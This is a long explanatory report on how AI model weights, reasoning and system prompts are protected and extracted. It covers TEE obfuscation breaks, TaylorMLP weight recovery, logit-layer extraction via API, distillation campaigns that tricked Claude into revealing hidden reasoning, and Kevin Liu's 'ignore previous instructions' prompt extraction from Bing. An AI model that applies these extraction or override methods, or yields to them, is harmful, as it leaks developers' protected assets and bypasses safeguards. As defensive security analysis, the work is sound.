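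Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and found that the attack also works on models with 405 billion weights. Using fresh noise for every calculation would stop the attack, but then the TEE would have to do the slow calculation again. The weakness is similar to reusing an initialization vector with AES-GCM.

### Matching hidden weights with a public model

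Other systems that split the work between a TEE and a GPU have a different weakness. They reorder the columns of a table of weights and multiply each column by a secret number before giving the table to the GPU. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats each column as an arrow. Reordering moves the arrows and multiplying changes their lengths, but their directions stay the same.

Companies often build a private model by training a public one further, which only slightly changes the directions of the columns in its weight tables. Suppose a column is (3, 4) in the public model and (3.1, 4.1) in the private one, and the protection multiplies the private column by 10 and moves it elsewhere in the table. An attacker who finds (31, 41) can see that it points almost the same way as (3, 4), and so work out its original position. The ArrowMatch attack matched columns this way with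 more than 98% accuracy and used a small number of the model's answers to correct their lengths. It broke all five protection schemes tested.

The same team then proposed ArrowCloak, which changes each column's direction by adding a different multiple of one secret arrow. They argued that undoing this was as hard as solving equations with small errors, the problem that ML-KEM's security relies on.

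Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that this argument ran in the wrong direction. To rely on a hard problem, designers have to show that anyone who could break their system could also solve the problem. ArrowCloak's designers had only rewritten their system's equation to look like the hard problem. That resemblance proves little, because the problem is often easy to solve when one step, taking remainders, is left out.

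A system can be secure even if the argument for it is faulty, so Liu and colleagues also attacked ArrowCloak itself. Every column contains some multiple of the same secret arrow, so the arrow is the strongest pattern across the columns and a standard calculation can find it. The attacker can then cancel it, much as in the noise example, and match what remains with the public model. In six tests, the attack put between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in the right place without querying the protected model. The table shows how well three of the recovered models worked.

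| Model and task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, recognising images | 92.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| BERT, judging whether a review is positive | 91.6% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, the same task | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.9% |

Using more secret arrows makes the attack less useful. With 512 of them, the recovered BERT agreed with the original only 48% of the time, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. But because most of BERT's columns contain just 768 numbers, removing 512 arrows from the results would take the TEE roughly as much calculation as doing the multiplication itself, leaving little reason to use the GPU.

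ArrowCloak stopped the attack it was built to stop, but Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, developed another attack that works on it and on two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO. They also designed a stronger protection, which reduced the accuracy of stolen copies to about what an attacker could reach without seeing the weights. They do not claim that it is secure in general, because they tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new design.

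Both of these newer attacks need the public model that the company started from. A model trained from scratch would be harder to match, but the attack on reused noise would still work because it does not need a public model.

### TaylorMLP and the missing proof

TaylorMLP is meant to protect weights without special hardware. The owner publishes a version of the weights transformed using a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near one point from a few numbers. The transformed model gives nearly the same answers but runs up to eight times more slowly, and the owner can reserve the original for authorised customers.

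Suppose one step of a model cubes a number and multiplies the result by a secret weight of 4. The cube of a number near 2 is (2 + h)³ = 8 + 12h + 6h² + h³, where h is the number's distance from 2. The owner multiplies the first three coefficients by 4 and publishes 32, 48 and 24, leaving out the last term because it is tiny when h is small. A user who knows h can then approximate the answer without knowing the weight. The starting point, 2, is also secret because it depends on another hidden number in the model.

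Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that both secrets can be calculated from the published numbers. Dividing 48 by 24 cancels the weight and leaves the starting point, 2. At that point, the coefficient of h² in the cube is 6, so the weight is 24 ÷ 6 = 4. Real models use more complicated curves, but a computer can solve the corresponding equations for each weight.

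The attack recovered at least 99.76% of the transformed weights in each of six models, with errors below 1%. Recovering the largest, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and would cost about 22 cents on a rented one. The attacker can then run the recovered model at full speed.

The TaylorMLP paper showed that the transformed model gave accurate answers and ran more slowly. It did not define exactly what an attacker should be unable to do, or prove that the transformation prevented it. Tests show only that particular attacks fail, whereas a proof can rule out every attack of a defined kind, provided the mathematical problem it relies on is hard to solve.

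Yang and colleagues suggest that proving a thief cannot recover the exact weights is the weakest goal, since a fast approximate copy may be just as useful. A stronger proof would show that nobody can get answers with less computation than the published version needs. They also recommend attacking the finished system, because a proof may not cover mistakes in the software. These checks matter more for published weights than for an online service, because the owner cannot recall downloaded copies.

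### SecNeuron's encrypted neurons

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) does give a security proof, but for a system with a different purpose, which is to control what customers can do with a model on their own computers. The system identifies the neurons, small groups of weights, that matter most for each task, and encrypts them with AES. Every customer downloads the same file but gets keys only for certain tasks. A hospital might be able to use the model for diagnosis but not for programming.

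The customer's software runs the model without any neurons it cannot decrypt. In tests, accuracy on forbidden tasks fell below 25%, while accuracy on permitted tasks fell by less than 2%. In one example, the model's success at writing malicious code fell from 59% to 15%.

The proof covers neurons for which a customer has no key, and it holds even if several customers combine their keys. The encryption does not stop the hospital from copying the neurons it is allowed to decrypt, and the designers leave preventing theft from a running model to other defences such as TEEs. If the hospital and a software company each copied their permitted neurons, they could combine them into a model that does both tasks. A customer might also train the neurons it can decrypt to do a forbidden task, which encrypting the other neurons cannot prevent.

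SecNeuron is therefore better suited to selling different features of a model than to keeping the model secret from its customers.

### What obfuscation does for code

Companies often obfuscate the code they send to users, which means rewriting it so that it does the same job but is harder to understand. A tool might rename a variable from "maximum_login_attempts" to "a" and delete the programmers' comments. Unlike encrypted code, obfuscated code can run without being decrypted with a key, so anyone who has it can study it. Its protection depends on how much time they are willing to spend.

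Developers can obfuscate models too. Huang and colleagues report that with a tool called DynaMO, an attack could extract 53% of the weights instead of 99%, but the model used 28% more memory. Developers can also turn the model into program code so that there is no separate model file to steal, but *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a tool that turns such programs back into models. Sun and colleagues point out that a thief may not need to understand an obfuscated model to use it.

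Obfuscation can be more worthwhile for ordinary code, especially if the company updates it often. By the time a competitor understands one version, a newer one may have replaced it. But this advantage disappears if the company publishes the unobfuscated code by mistake.

### The exposure of Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model on a server. Anthropic normally publishes the program in a scrambled form. In the accidental release of March 2026, version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a file that developers use to translate scrambled code back into the original when looking for errors.

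Trend Micro, a security company, reports that the 59.8 MB file contained the complete original code, about 1,900 files, so nobody had to break any encryption or work through the scrambled code. Bun, the tool that built the release, creates source maps by default, and Anthropic's list of files to leave out did not cover them.

Most of the leaked code was a harness, the software that gives the model instructions for using other tools and limits what it may do. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) explains that some of Claude Code's abilities come from this harness and not from the model, so competitors could learn from it. Besides the system prompts, the files contained switches for unreleased features, according to *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (Expert Insights, 2026).

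They did not contain the weights of any Claude model, and Anthropic said they exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Someone with the code could adapt the harness to another company's model, but would still need Anthropic's service to use Claude. A security researcher who spoke to Nolan was more concerned that the code might reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which could help attackers look for ways around its safeguards.

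Anthropic withdrew the release, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Newser's *Anthropic Accidently Leaks Code Behind Its Hit Tool* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic pushed GitHub to remove more than 8,000 copies. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

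A company that sends a program to users should expect some of them to read it eventually, even if it makes no mistakes. Obfuscation may delay them, but passwords and access keys should still never be in the program. Any check that has to work against a hostile user belongs on the company's server, where the user cannot remove it.

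## Can a model be copied by asking it questions?

Customers must be able to read a chatbot's answers, so neither stronger encryption nor a TEE can stop them from saving the answers and using them to copy the model.

The difficulty of copying a model depends on the goal. Calculating its weights requires very precise information about its outputs. Distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first one's answers, requires only ordinary text, but a lot of it. Getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt may take only one message.

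### Solving for the weights of a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models exactly from services run by Amazon and BigML (*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, 2016). Customers of such services could train a model on their own data, and some services let them charge others for its predictions. A common type of model was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability.

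Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that a borrower will default from one input, the number of missed payments. The model multiplies this number by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total to a probability using a public formula. It returns 0.731 for no missed payments and 0.953 for one. Reversing the formula gives totals of 1 and 3, so the constant is 1 and the weight is 2. Two questions are therefore enough to copy the whole model. A model of this kind with 100 inputs has 100 weights and a constant, and 101 questions are normally enough to copy it.

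Tramèr and colleagues copied one Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes. On BigML, they rebuilt two decision trees, which sort cases through a series of tests, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched the originals on every input the researchers tried. The researchers had trained the original models in their own accounts, so no company lost anything.

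A service can make its model harder to copy by returning only the verdict, such as "good loan" or "bad loan", without the probability. The researchers could still make copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### How a list of scores reveals a hidden layer

A chatbot's model has billions of weights, connected in ways too complex to work out with simple equations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered only the last layer of models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

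Before choosing the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In LLaMA-7B, an openly available model, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the list has 32,000.

The table below shows a toy model with five words and a hidden vector of two numbers. To get the score for "rain" after prompt A, the model multiplies the row (2, 1) by the hidden vector (1, 2), which gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

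| Word | Row of W | Score after prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Score after prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Score after prompt C, hidden vector (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| no | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| maybe | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| rain | 2, 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| sun | 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The attacker sees only the scores. Each score after prompt C is the sum of the scores after A and B, because C's hidden vector is the sum of the other two. The scores after any fourth prompt would also be a mixture of those after A and B, such as three times A minus B, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Five unrelated scores would not follow this pattern. The rank is the number of columns the attacker needs before every new column is a mixture of the earlier ones. Here it is two, the size of the hidden vector.

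For a real model, the attacker sends thousands of random prompts and stacks the lists of scores. Computers round their numbers, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. To deal with this, Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits the stack into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. The strengths drop sharply where the real patterns end and only rounding errors remain. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The method came within one of the true size for five of the six open models tested. It gave 757 for the sixth, GPT-2 small, whose hidden vector has 768 numbers but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

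The same scores also reveal most of what is in W. In the toy model, putting columns A and B side by side gives the pairs (1, 3) for "yes", (3, 4) for "maybe" and (4, 7) for "rain". The stolen pair for "rain" is the sum of the other two, just as the row for "rain" in W is the sum of the rows for "yes" and "maybe". The stolen pairs keep all such relations because they are W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table, which is what "up to a linear change" means. Questions alone cannot determine W completely, because a different W would give the same answers if the earlier layers made the opposite change.

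### What the attack cost and how OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI's service gave customers the logarithms of the five highest token probabilities, not the scores for every token. It also let them add a bias to chosen tokens to make the model more or less likely to use them. Carlini and colleagues used the most likely token as a reference and added a large bias to four others, which pushed all four into the top five. After they subtracted the bias, the gaps between the reported values matched the gaps between the original scores. They could cover the whole vocabulary by repeating this with four new tokens at a time.

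| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that the sizes were right. It asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models, and the researchers did not extract those models' last layers.

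The last layer is a small part of a large model and can't run a chatbot on its own. In LLaMA-7B it holds 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is just under 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-weight version it holds about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues knew of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and they saw no obvious way to reach the next one because non-linear functions lie in between. The attack does reveal a model's width, which companies like to keep secret and which is a clue to its total size.

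OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, adopting measures like those the paper proposes. One is to remove the bias option or replace it with a list of banned tokens, which blocks the attack. A milder measure is to refuse requests that use the bias and the log probabilities together, which makes the attack roughly ten times more expensive but does not stop it. An attacker who can set only the bias can raise it for one token until the model picks that token, and the amount of bias needed reveals the token's score. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when both options were available.

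These restrictions also hurt honest developers, who use the bias to keep a model's answers within a fixed format, such as only "yes" or "no". An owner can instead mislead the attacker by adding random numbers to the hidden vector and extra columns to W. With this trick, GPT-2 small appeared to have a hidden size of 1,024.

### Whole networks, on a laboratory scale

Other researchers try to recover every weight, but in much smaller networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats a network like a cipher and its weights like the key. Its attack works on networks that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

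Suppose one neuron computes 2x + 3y − 12 and passes the result through ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. As the attacker slowly raises x or y, the network's output follows a straight line, which bends when the neuron switches on. If the slope changes by 10 in the x direction and by 15 in the y direction, the neuron's two weights must be in the ratio 2 to 3. The attacker does not need their exact size, because doubling a neuron's weights and halving its effect on the next layer gives the same output. The attacker can work out the constant from the position of the bend. The attacker repeats this for every neuron in the first layer and then uses the recovered layer to work on the second.

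According to the 2020 paper, noise, detection or label-only answers would defeat its attack. Later work has weakened the label-only defence. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes several attacks that need only labels such as "dog" or "car" and work by studying where the label changes. The first attack's running time grew exponentially, while a later one's grows far more slowly in principle. However, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that neurons that are almost always on are a serious obstacle, because they hardly ever produce a bend, and catching one becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The researchers suggest recovering such neurons from their effect on later layers.

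Kurian and Aysu, engineers at North Carolina State University, developed a defence that makes neurons hard to tell apart. It trains the network to give neurons in the same layer similar weights. The university's *Protecting the IP of AI Systems* reports that this changed accuracy by less than 1%, and quotes Aysu as saying an attack "doesn't have a path forward". Aysu also expected somebody to find a way round it eventually.

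That defence was broken in less than a year. The old attack measured each bend separately, then grouped measurements that seemed to come from the same neuron. It matched two measurements if enough of their weights agreed, so it could group neurons with weights (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9) because three of the four numbers match. The defence disrupted this grouping, but the measurements still contained the information needed to recover the weights. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared all the weights at once instead. On six small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the share of first-layer neurons recovered, apart from each neuron's sign and scale, rose from none to all. The largest error was about one part in five million.

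Chatbots use Transformers, which stack many complicated blocks. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered one complete block of just over a million weights. The attack needed between a quarter and half a query per weight, which was possible because each answer contained 256 numbers. Even with the coarse 16-bit numbers common in practice, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 1%.

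Their attacker can feed any numbers into the block and read its output. A chatbot's user can send only tokens, which then pass through dozens of blocks, and usually gets back only text. Llama 3.1 8B also has more than 7,000 times as many weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), a more theoretical study of a simplified model, also says that its results have no immediate consequences. These attacks are far from recovering a commercial chatbot, but they are improving quickly. Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI contributed substantially to their paper, so progress may not depend only on the field's few specialists.

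### The campaigns to distil Claude

A competitor can avoid all this mathematics by distilling the model, which means training another model, called the student, to imitate it. The student can have a completely different architecture, and its weights will not match the original's. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it without permission.

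In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. They mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming, using tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and used the grades for training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

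The campaigns grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further activity by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges in later campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
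| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

SenseTime bought some transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' prompts, much like the resellers Dragos caught. A company that buys transcripts does not need its own account, so Anthropic cannot stop it by closing accounts.

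Several of the companies tried to get Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer. This is especially useful for training because a student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic withholds the full reasoning and gives customers a summary with a "signature", a reference that its server uses to look up the original later in the conversation. Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. It did not have to break the encryption that protects the reasoning, because Anthropic's own server retrieved the text. Anthropic has since begun blocking new accounts from changing the messages that come before the reasoning, a common way of tricking Claude into revealing it.

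### What the US government added

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memorandum promised information sharing and help with defences, and said the government would explore ways to hold those responsible to account (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). It mentions tens of thousands of proxy accounts (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*) but does not name any companies (Defense One, 2026). The figures of 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges come from Anthropic.

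In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and accused them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That cannot be right as written, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and R1 had been available since January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake is a reason to be careful with the rest of the list.

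### How much ability can the answers transfer?

Even the largest campaign collected little text by the standards of AI training. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain about 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 14.8 trillion, about 100 times as many. The 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February would equal about 0.001% of V3's training text. Programming sessions can be much longer than 1,000 tokens, but these amounts are still better suited to improving an existing model than to training one from scratch.

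A small amount of the right text can still improve a model a lot. In 2025, DeepSeek reported distilling its own R1 into other companies' open models. It trained one of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The Qwen model then scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model by trial and error, without R1's answers, the model scored only 47%.

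In that experiment, DeepSeek had advantages that an outsider lacks. It had R1's full reasoning and could discard bad examples, and answers to mathematics problems are easy to check. A high score on one test is also weak evidence of rare knowledge or of skill at long, messy tasks. According to Defense One, the White House concedes in its memorandum that distilled models do not match the original's full performance, though they can look comparable on selected tests.

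Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in the targeted skills from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its September report gives no figures. The company also has an interest in this conclusion because it supports limits on chip exports to China. In February, it argued that Chinese progress, which some people cite as proof that those limits fail, depends in significant part on American models. Just Security's article favours sanctions on the Chinese companies but accepts that the public record "does not yet show how central" distillation is to any of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about China's AI sector as a whole.

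There is good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale and that it can transfer particular skills cheaply, but much weaker evidence that the accused companies would be far behind without it. A student model that gains these skills does not automatically gain the safeguards that lead the original to refuse dangerous requests.

### Getting a chatbot to repeat its instructions

A system prompt is easier to copy than a skill, because its exact words are in the model's input. In February 2023, a student named Kevin Liu asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and write out what was at the beginning of the document above. It replied with a list of rules that included its internal name, Sydney, and Microsoft confirmed the rules were genuine.

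Encrypting the stored prompt would not have helped, because the model has to read it in plaintext along with the user's message. The operator can tell the model to keep the prompt secret, but that is only another instruction, and a user can try to get the model to ignore it. A filter that blocks answers containing the prompt's exact words fails if the user asks for the prompt in French or with a dash between the letters. Distillers used the same trick on Claude when they asked it to translate its reasoning.

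The model may also invent a plausible prompt, so a careful attacker asks in several new conversations and checks whether the same text comes back. A leaked prompt does most operators little harm, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own Claude apps. The damage is serious only if the prompt contains something users should never see, such as a password or another customer's details. The only reliable protection is to leave such things out.

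### Defences against copying, and their cost to honest users

Hiding the scores is the best defence against calculating weights, but it does nothing against distillation, which needs only the text that every customer receives. Hiding the reasoning makes that text less useful for training, but it also leaves honest users with only a summary when they want to check how the model reached an answer.

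Rate limits would have to be very strict to hinder copying. The 16 million exchanges disclosed in February average about 670 per account over the whole period. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 each. A programmer using an AI agent on a large project could plausibly make hundreds of requests in a day, so a limit low enough to hinder Alibaba would also interrupt paying customers.

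The number of accounts matters more, which is why companies check identities. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that gets around these checks. Sellers supply foreign phone numbers and forged documents, and some travel to poor countries to recruit real people for in-person verification. Most of the money comes from students, programmers and hobbyists in China who want to use American models that are not sold there. They often pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because the sellers also sell logs of customers' conversations to AI companies. Distillers therefore benefit from a market that would exist without them. Anthropic requires identity checks only when it sees signs of abuse, so most customers do not have to provide a passport.

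Developers can detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. This has had some success. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, though MiniMax had collected 13 million exchanges by the time of the February disclosure. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary customers' requests to make detection harder.

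The privacy measures described earlier make copying harder to detect because they leave the provider less evidence to search. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law has limited this.

The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that training on them helps less. This is difficult because the answers have to be bad enough to spoil the training but good enough to escape notice, and according to the agencies' advisory, the companies test answers for such countermeasures. If the provider suspects the wrong account, an honest customer gets a worse answer without knowing it. That could matter a great deal to someone asking about a drug dose or a fault in a program.

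Defending one model sometimes mainly shifts the copying to others. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up after safeguards against dangerous requests spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Uren expects direct action against particular companies to deter distillation better than more checks on users would. Alibaba, for example, has American investors and US operations. But in June the US government held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report that Uren cites.

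## What does encryption add against a determined thief of the weights?

A thief who copies the weights gets the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces, and can run it without the owner's safeguards or an account that the owner could close. Some of the thieves with the most to gain are patient and well funded. According to RAND, most intrusions by highly capable groups go undiscovered for years.

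To get around encryption at rest, a determined thief has to find either the weights in plaintext or a person or program with permission to decrypt them.

### Routes to the plaintext weights

An attacker who takes over an administrator's account may be able to change the key service's rules. The attack may begin far from the data centre. The people who broke into LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords in encrypted form, started with an employee's home computer. RAND reports that they used a flaw in a media program for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

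The thief can recruit an employee instead of hacking one, and the employee need not know who is really asking. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help what they believe is a campaign group, and another might accept money to try out a "demo product". The recruiter can also ask for one harmless-looking file and then threaten to report the employee for handing it over.

A single flaw in the serving software may also be enough to expose the weights, as one exposed users' prompts at NEAR AI. An attacker who gets into the build system, which turns source code into finished programs, can add malicious code that the company itself then installs. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious component into PyTorch, which many companies use to train and run models.

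Robbers who carry off a server get only ciphertext, because the plaintext in its memory disappears soon after the power goes off. An intruder who attaches something to a running server may get much more. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

| Route | Encryption at rest | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk or backup | Closes it, if the key is elsewhere | Adds little |
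| Key service | Leaves it open | Narrows it, if the key goes only to attested machines |
| Administrator's account | Stops only accounts that cannot use the key | Narrows it |
| Bribed insider | Stops only insiders who cannot use the key | Narrows it, except for staff who approve the protected software |
| Flaw in the serving software | Leaves it open | Leaves it open if the flaw is inside the TEE |
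| Build system | Leaves it open | Narrows it, if others can inspect and rebuild the code |
| Physical access to a running server | Leaves it open | Narrows it, though cheap equipment has defeated it |

Encryption at rest fully protects the weights only against theft of a disk or backup. RAND warns that strong protection against one route of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

### RAND's five security levels

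RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is meant to stop a more capable type of attacker and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Where encryption comes in |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate effort | 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a key management system |
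| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | No stronger cipher, but separate machines for weights and keys |
| SL4 | State hackers in their standard operations | Confidential computing, with the key created and kept inside the TEE |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights in an isolated network or in special hardware that cannot output them |

The longer keys at SL2 make little practical difference, since nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys at SL1 either. Managing the keys properly and requiring people to log in to use them matter more. At SL3, most of the new measures limit what people with legitimate access can do.

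Reaching SL4 takes more than buying servers with a confidential mode. RAND says the TEE should resist physical attacks and run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. GPUs with confidential features did not resist physical attacks in 2024. As the attacks on server memory showed, chipmakers still do not promise protection against them.

For SL5, RAND proposes a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules can use a key without revealing it. The new one would hold the whole model and answer questions, but would have no command to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. RAND also recommends that companies at this level have no way to recover a lost key, since a thief could use the recovery procedure too.

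RAND recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail.

The levels are based more on expert judgement than on measurement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, even though they considered it unready for everyday use in mid-2024.

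RAND's later guide to deploying AI systems is simpler and does not tailor its advice to particular attackers. Besides the encryption and access limits mentioned earlier, RAND recommends hardware-based encryption for stored copies, regular backups, isolated storage and checks that nobody has altered the weights. Encryption matters more with regular backups because they create more copies to guard.

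### Where the leading companies stand

AI companies rarely say which level they have reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis written after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, rates their security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. If that is right, they are prepared for criminal groups and many insiders, but not for a serious effort by a state.

Some AI developers may not have reached even SL2. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND's SL2 measures rule out. The speaker says this will probably become less common.

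RAND said in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now tries to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres.

### Approval by two people and access for few

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague, gives a reason and gets temporary access. A thief with one stolen login then has to deceive, bribe or hack a second person.

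An attacker who controls two employees' computers could still use one to propose a harmful change and the other to approve it in the middle of the night. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends waiting at least 24 hours before a change to the software that handles the weights takes effect, so that other people have time to notice and block it. Requiring two people's approval is also useless if an emergency override lets one person skip it.

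The company should also reduce the number of people and machines with access to plaintext. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places and letting at most 20 people make copies. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them if the output is limited.

Other employees can use the model through a narrow interface, such as one that accepts text and returns text. The interface needs careful design, because even a function that returns one weight per call could let a program rebuild a 500-billion-weight model by calling it 500 billion times.

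These limits can hinder research because popular programs for finding errors in a model, or for studying how it works, need access to all the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Someone who gets past these controls still has to move the weights out of the building or across the network. A company can make this harder by limiting how much data its protected machines can send out. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits like this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and its systems can block unusual outgoing traffic that they detect. The company hopes to make the limits low enough that even an attacker who has taken over much of its network would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed.

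Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 22 hours. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days, which gives the company far more time to notice.

The thief may not need the whole terabyte, because RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits, the thief could shrink the file to 250 GB before sending it and cut the transfer time to a quarter. The table also includes RAND's suggested limit of 400 KB an hour for researchers who run their own code on the weights.

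| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights, 1 TB | Four-bit copy, 250 GB | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 6 hours | 3 millionths of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 0.3 thousandths of a second |
| 400 KB per hour | 285 years | 71 years | 0.3 seconds |

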